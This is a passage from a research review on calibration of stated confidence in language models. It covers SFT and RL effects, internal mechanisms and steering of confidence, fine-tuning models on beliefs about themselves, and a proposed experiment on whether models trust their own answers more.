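SFT nearly eliminated the calibration error without reducing overall accuracy. The copy trained with GRPO gives some evidence that ability can also improve without changing the trait, because its accuracy rose by 2.4 points while its confidence stayed extreme. Xie and colleagues sorted its answers to yes-or-no reading questions into ten equal groups by confidence. Nine groups had an average confidence of 100% to three decimal places, but their accuracy ranged from 72% to 99%. The GRPO copy's calibration error fell slightly because it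 answered more questions correctly, not because its confidence became a better guide to which answers were right.

The repaired model could also express degrees of doubt. Xie and colleagues let a system look up documents whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. As they raised the threshold from 10% to 90%, the share of questions that triggered a search rose from 25% to 31% with the original model and from 2% to 84% with the SFT copy.

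SFT made confident errors more common in Tülu 3, so using SFT can't by itself explain Xie and colleagues' results. Their training examples were different. They included the model's own answers, each labelled correct or incorrect, so that it could learn how often it was wrong. They also replaced the original solutions with correct ones the model had written. On school mathematics problems, training on the original solutions lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on the model's own solutions raised it to 94.6%.

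Xie and colleagues say that SFT restored calibration that RL had destroyed, but they didn't test the Qwen model before its developers applied RL, so they only inferred the original loss. They also used the same seven tasks for training and testing. Their results show that a developer can teach calibration on familiar kinds of question, but not whether the improvement extends to other kinds.

The repaired model was well calibrated even when it judged an answer it had just given, so good calibration doesn't require hiding who wrote the answer, for example by moving it to the user's turn. The training may have removed a bias towards the model's own answers, or it may have given the model a more accurate picture of its own reliability. Showing the repaired model identical answers attributed to different authors would help distinguish these explanations.

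Developers can also protect calibration during RL. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) describes how rewarding calibration reduces accuracy. Its solution is to have the model state its confidence after reasoning and to reward the two separately, applying each reward only to its own tokens. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that rewards alone may not be enough, because at the start of RL a model states only a few different confidence values for a question, which leaves the reward little to select from. Supervised calibration training before RL doubled the number of values the model tried and improved calibration while preserving accuracy.

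### How a model computes the confidence it states

Confidence would be easier to change on its own if the model computed it separately from the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) investigated this in Gemma 3 (27 billion weights). The prompt contained a question, the model's own answer, a line break, and then a request to rate confidence. The model's internal state at the line break can't draw on later text, so any confidence stored there can't have been prompted by the request.

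The researchers found such a store. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, mostly in layers 21 to 25. Steering just before the rating also worked, but in later layers (30 to 35). Steering at the token after the line break or at the position from which the model had begun its answer had no effect.

Two further interventions helped rule out other explanations. When the researchers copied the line-break state from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, the model stated lower confidence, although the question and answer were unchanged. Copying between two high-confidence cases did not have this effect. The researchers then used a shorter prompt and blocked information from flowing between positions. Blocking it from the line break to the rating changed the rating's first token in about 21% of cases. Blocking it from the question and answer to the rating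 changed that token in about 10%, no more than a control did. The model seems to assess the answer as soon as it is complete, store the result, and retrieve it when asked.

The model's state at the line break after the answer stores more than how probable the words were. That state explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10%. This fits the signal for commitment that Kumaran found in Gemma 4, which also appeared mostly after the answer.

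*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar split inside models. The direction that carries information about accuracy was almost unrelated to the one that controls stated confidence, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. Steering the second direction to match the accuracy information read from the first reduced calibration error. Steering also transferred from base models to post-trained ones, so part of the mechanism for stating confidence probably predates post-training. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated confidence to a small set of components and improved calibration by intervening on a few of them.

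These findings explain how a developer could change a model's stated confidence without making its answers worse, since the model assesses an answer after completing it. They don't show that the model treats the answer as its own when assessing it. Repeating the line-break experiment with the same answer attributed to another author would test that directly.

### Steering confidence

A change in stated confidence might be only a change in wording, so in their study of behaviour, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence affects the decision to answer at all. For each factual question, Gemma 3 could choose one of four answers or abstain. The steering direction was the difference between the model's average internal states in 25 cases where it strongly favoured an answer over abstaining and 25 where it favoured one only weakly. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction shouldn't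 simply separate right answers from wrong ones.

Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, with 59.2% accuracy on the questions Gemma answered. The strongest steering towards high confidence reduced abstention to 7.0%, with 53.7% accuracy on the questions it answered.

The small difference in accuracy doesn't settle whether ability was affected, because the model answered different questions in the two cases. Accuracy should fall a little when the model stops skipping the questions it finds hardest, even if its ability hasn't changed. Gemma correctly answered about 20% of all questions under low-confidence steering (33.5% answered × 59.2% of those correct) and about 50% under high-confidence steering (93.0% × 53.7%), so with low confidence it withheld many answers that it could have got right. Steering the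 model without letting it abstain, and scoring every question, would measure ability properly.

A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the other options, and 26% to a change in how much confidence the model required before answering. This division is not clear-cut, because the researchers built the steering direction from the contrast between answering and abstaining, so it may partly represent a willingness to answer. In either case, the direction has no evident connection to the Assistant. The experiment therefore shows that confidence drives behaviour, but not that it comes from a self-model.

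### Training a belief about the self

A more direct approach is to change what the model says about itself and see whether its confidence changes too. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases its design on Aaron Beck's theory of depression, in which a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes how a person reacts, what they notice and whether they try. The study uses three pairs of opposite beliefs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable.

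Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o write roughly 343 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, for each of the six beliefs. The events were the same for every belief, and the reactions almost never named the belief. The researchers then fine-tuned ten post-trained models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on one belief at a time. The system prompt presented the model as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor.

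The test of whether a belief had spread used 96 new situations, each with six possible replies, one per belief. The reply with the highest average log-probability per token counted as the model's choice. On kinds of question absent from the training, such as why an event happened, the models chose the reply expressing the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before. The effect was weaker but still present with an ordinary assistant prompt.

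The researchers also tested behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B (trained three times), Qwen3 8B and a small Gemma 4 model. Each range in the table covers these five sets of models and gives the result for the negative belief minus the result for the positive one. The differences are in percentage points, except for stated confidence, which is on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Behaviour | Worthless − worthy | Unlovable − lovable | Incapable − capable |
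|---|---|---|---|
| States a need of its own | −15.3 to −6.9 | −6.2 to −0.6 | −7.9 to −1.7 |
| Answers "I don't know" | +0.8 to +7.4 | −0.6 to +6.2 | +6.8 to +15.8 |
| Stops after being told it is wrong | +1.9 to +12.5 | +0.1 to +9.8 | +9.2 to +13.9 |
| Gives up on hard problems | +10.2 to +14.4 | −1.6 to +10.7 | +9.4 to +20.9 |
| Stated confidence | −2.45 to −1.39 | −1.36 to −0.85 | −2.33 to −0.73 |
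| Accuracy on factual questions | −5.5 to −1.5 | −1.5 to +2.5 | −4.0 to −0.5 |

Two effects depended on which belief was trained, as the researchers had predicted. In every set, beliefs about worth had the largest effect on stating a need, and beliefs about competence had the largest effect on saying "I don't know". Beliefs about competence also had the largest effect on stopping after criticism, but in Llama and Gemma the effect of worth was nearly as large. Stated confidence and giving up on hard problems depended instead on whether the tone of the training was negative or positive. Models trained to believe they were worthless lost about as much confidence as models trained to believe they were incapable, or more.

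The result for "I don't know" is the best evidence that a self-description can change a model's behaviour without changing what it knows. Without that option, the incapable and capable versions answered about the same number of questions correctly. On questions that both got right, the incapable version gave "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the capable version did. In Qwen, the probability was 20.3% for the incapable version and 3.6% for the capable one. The reactions used in training contained the phrase only four times, so the models can't have learned much from its wording.

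To control for ability, the models were also tested on a separate set of 200 factual questions. In Llama and Gemma, accuracy differed by at most 2.5 points between opposite beliefs. That is only five questions, and a test this small could miss a minor loss. In Qwen3 8B, accuracy was 1.5 to 5.5 points lower with the negative beliefs, so the traits were not fully separated from ability. Accuracy on questions about social situations fell further with the negative beliefs in every model, by 4 to 18 points. These beliefs did impair some abilities, perhaps because a gloomy character misjudges what other people think.

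Commitment changed only in Llama. When a user objected, Llama trained to be incapable changed its answer 11 to 47 points more often than Llama trained to be capable. In Qwen and Gemma, the difference was almost zero.

It is uncertain whether the training altered a representation of the self. When Wu and colleagues presented the same sentences as the thoughts of someone called Sam, 75% to 81% of the spread remained. With either presentation, the models' judgements about themselves, Sam and a third person changed by similar amounts, so the models may have learned that people in general are incapable. Another check suggests that some of the change was only a greater tendency to give certain replies, whatever the question. After the researchers subtracted how likely Llama was to give each reply to the prompt "Say something", the spread fell from about 22 points to 6 and was no longer greater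 for the trained belief than for others of the same tone.

A description in the prompt reproduced the behavioural effects of training in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. This fits the persona selection model, because both prompts and training give evidence about what kind of character is speaking. The effects are harder to explain by rewards for confident answers, because this training contained no rewards and almost no factual questions. But the study compares opposite beliefs with each other, so it doesn't show that an ordinary Assistant is overconfident because it represents itself as capable, or that a humbler belief would make it better calibrated. Models trained to see themselves as incapable withheld answers they could have given correctly, so the training introduced a new error instead of correcting overconfidence.

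### Training away choice-supportive bias

Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, tried to remove choice-supportive bias, a trait that depends more clearly on the model's own actions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Qwen3 (235 billion weights) and DeepSeek-R1 on 2,500 artificial examples. In 2,000 of these, the model assessed the same feature, such as a modular design, once as part of a chosen option and once as part of a rejected one. The other 500 required it to answer from the facts it was given.

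In the first test, the model chose between options and then described their neutral features. GPT-4o scored how far each description favoured the option, from −5 to +5. Before training, GPT-4o mini scored 1.76 for chosen options and −2.54 for rejected ones. After training, the scores were 0.13 and −0.10. The second test measured whether the model credited its chosen option with too many good features when recalling which features had belonged to which option. Across the four models, the training reduced the bias by an average of 94.3% in descriptions and 81.5% in memory.

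The two forms of bias didn't always change together. Training on the 2,000 paired examples alone cut the bias in descriptions by 88.2% but increased the bias in memory by 20.5%. If a single tendency to favour one's own choices caused both, both should have weakened. The models may instead have separate habits that look alike. However, the memory bias started small in some models, which makes percentage changes unstable.

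The only other task in the study was BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, where the average score moved from 0.909 to 0.916. That rules out an obvious increase in stereotyping, but BBQ doesn't measure mathematics, coding or general knowledge. The memory test doesn't show whether the models remembered more or less overall, because its figures appear to be shares of a total. For GPT-4o mini, the figures for chosen and rejected options went from 0.661 and 0.340 to 0.466 and 0.534, and each pair adds up to about 1. Zhuang and colleagues also didn't test whether the trained models would still stick with a visible answer, as Gemma did in the latitude experiments.

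### The missing experiment

Existing experiments vary one thing at a time. Huang and colleagues tracked confident errors through the training stages of Tülu 3, but every answer was the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues changed the apparent author, but only in finished models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list both this ownership effect and rewards for guessing as causes of poor calibration, but they don't measure how much each contributes. A test that did so would vary the apparent author and the persona in the base, SFT, DPO and RL versions of one model.

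The answers would come from a fixed pool, and each answer's stated author would be unrelated to whether it is right. The prompt would attribute each answer to the model itself, to the user, or to another model described as equally accurate. The answer should stay in the same place when the attribution changes, and a separate condition should move it between turns. Because a base model has no turns, every version of the model would also receive the exchange as a plain dialogue between named speakers.

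To test the persona's effect, researchers would have each version of the model answer as the Assistant, in an unrelated role, and while they steered it away from the Assistant. As a control, they would steer it equally strongly in random directions. They could also use activation capping to hold the model near the Assistant while it plays the unrelated role.

The most useful quantity is the gap in confidence C between identical answers with different authors,

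G = C(own) − C(other model)

and how much that gap shrinks when the Assistant is weakened:

ΔG = G(Assistant) − G(weakened)

Suppose a model is 85% confident in its own answers and 70% confident in another model's, so G is 15 points. If steering lowers these to 70% and 68%, G falls by 13 points, and the persona affects how much more the model trusts its own answers. If steering lowers them to 75% and 60%, the model has become less confident in general, and ΔG is zero.

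| Account | Over the training stages | With different authors | When steering weakens the Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training raises confidence everywhere | Confidence rises for every author | No gap | No change |
| Training raises confidence in the Assistant's turn | Confidence rises for any answer in that turn | No gap if the answer stays in place | No change |
| Training produces a confident character | Confidence rises for every author | No gap | Confidence falls equally for every author |
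| Post-training creates a self-model | A gap appears after the base stage | Confidence is highest for the model's own answers | The gap shrinks |
| The model imitates how people talk | The base model already has a gap | Confidence is highest for the speaker's own answers | The gap remains for whichever character speaks |

The researchers would need to measure accuracy in the same runs, by having each version answer every question again under each persona. None of the accounts requires accuracy to change when only the persona does. They should also record whether confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones. For models that reason before answering, *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* gives reason to measure confidence before, during and after the reasoning, because the same signal can be reliable at one point and misleading at another.

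The experiment needs no new training, because the models from every stage of Olmo 3's training are public. The version that went straight from pretraining to RL would be especially informative, since a gap there would suggest that a model can come to favour its own answers without examples of the Assistant to imitate.
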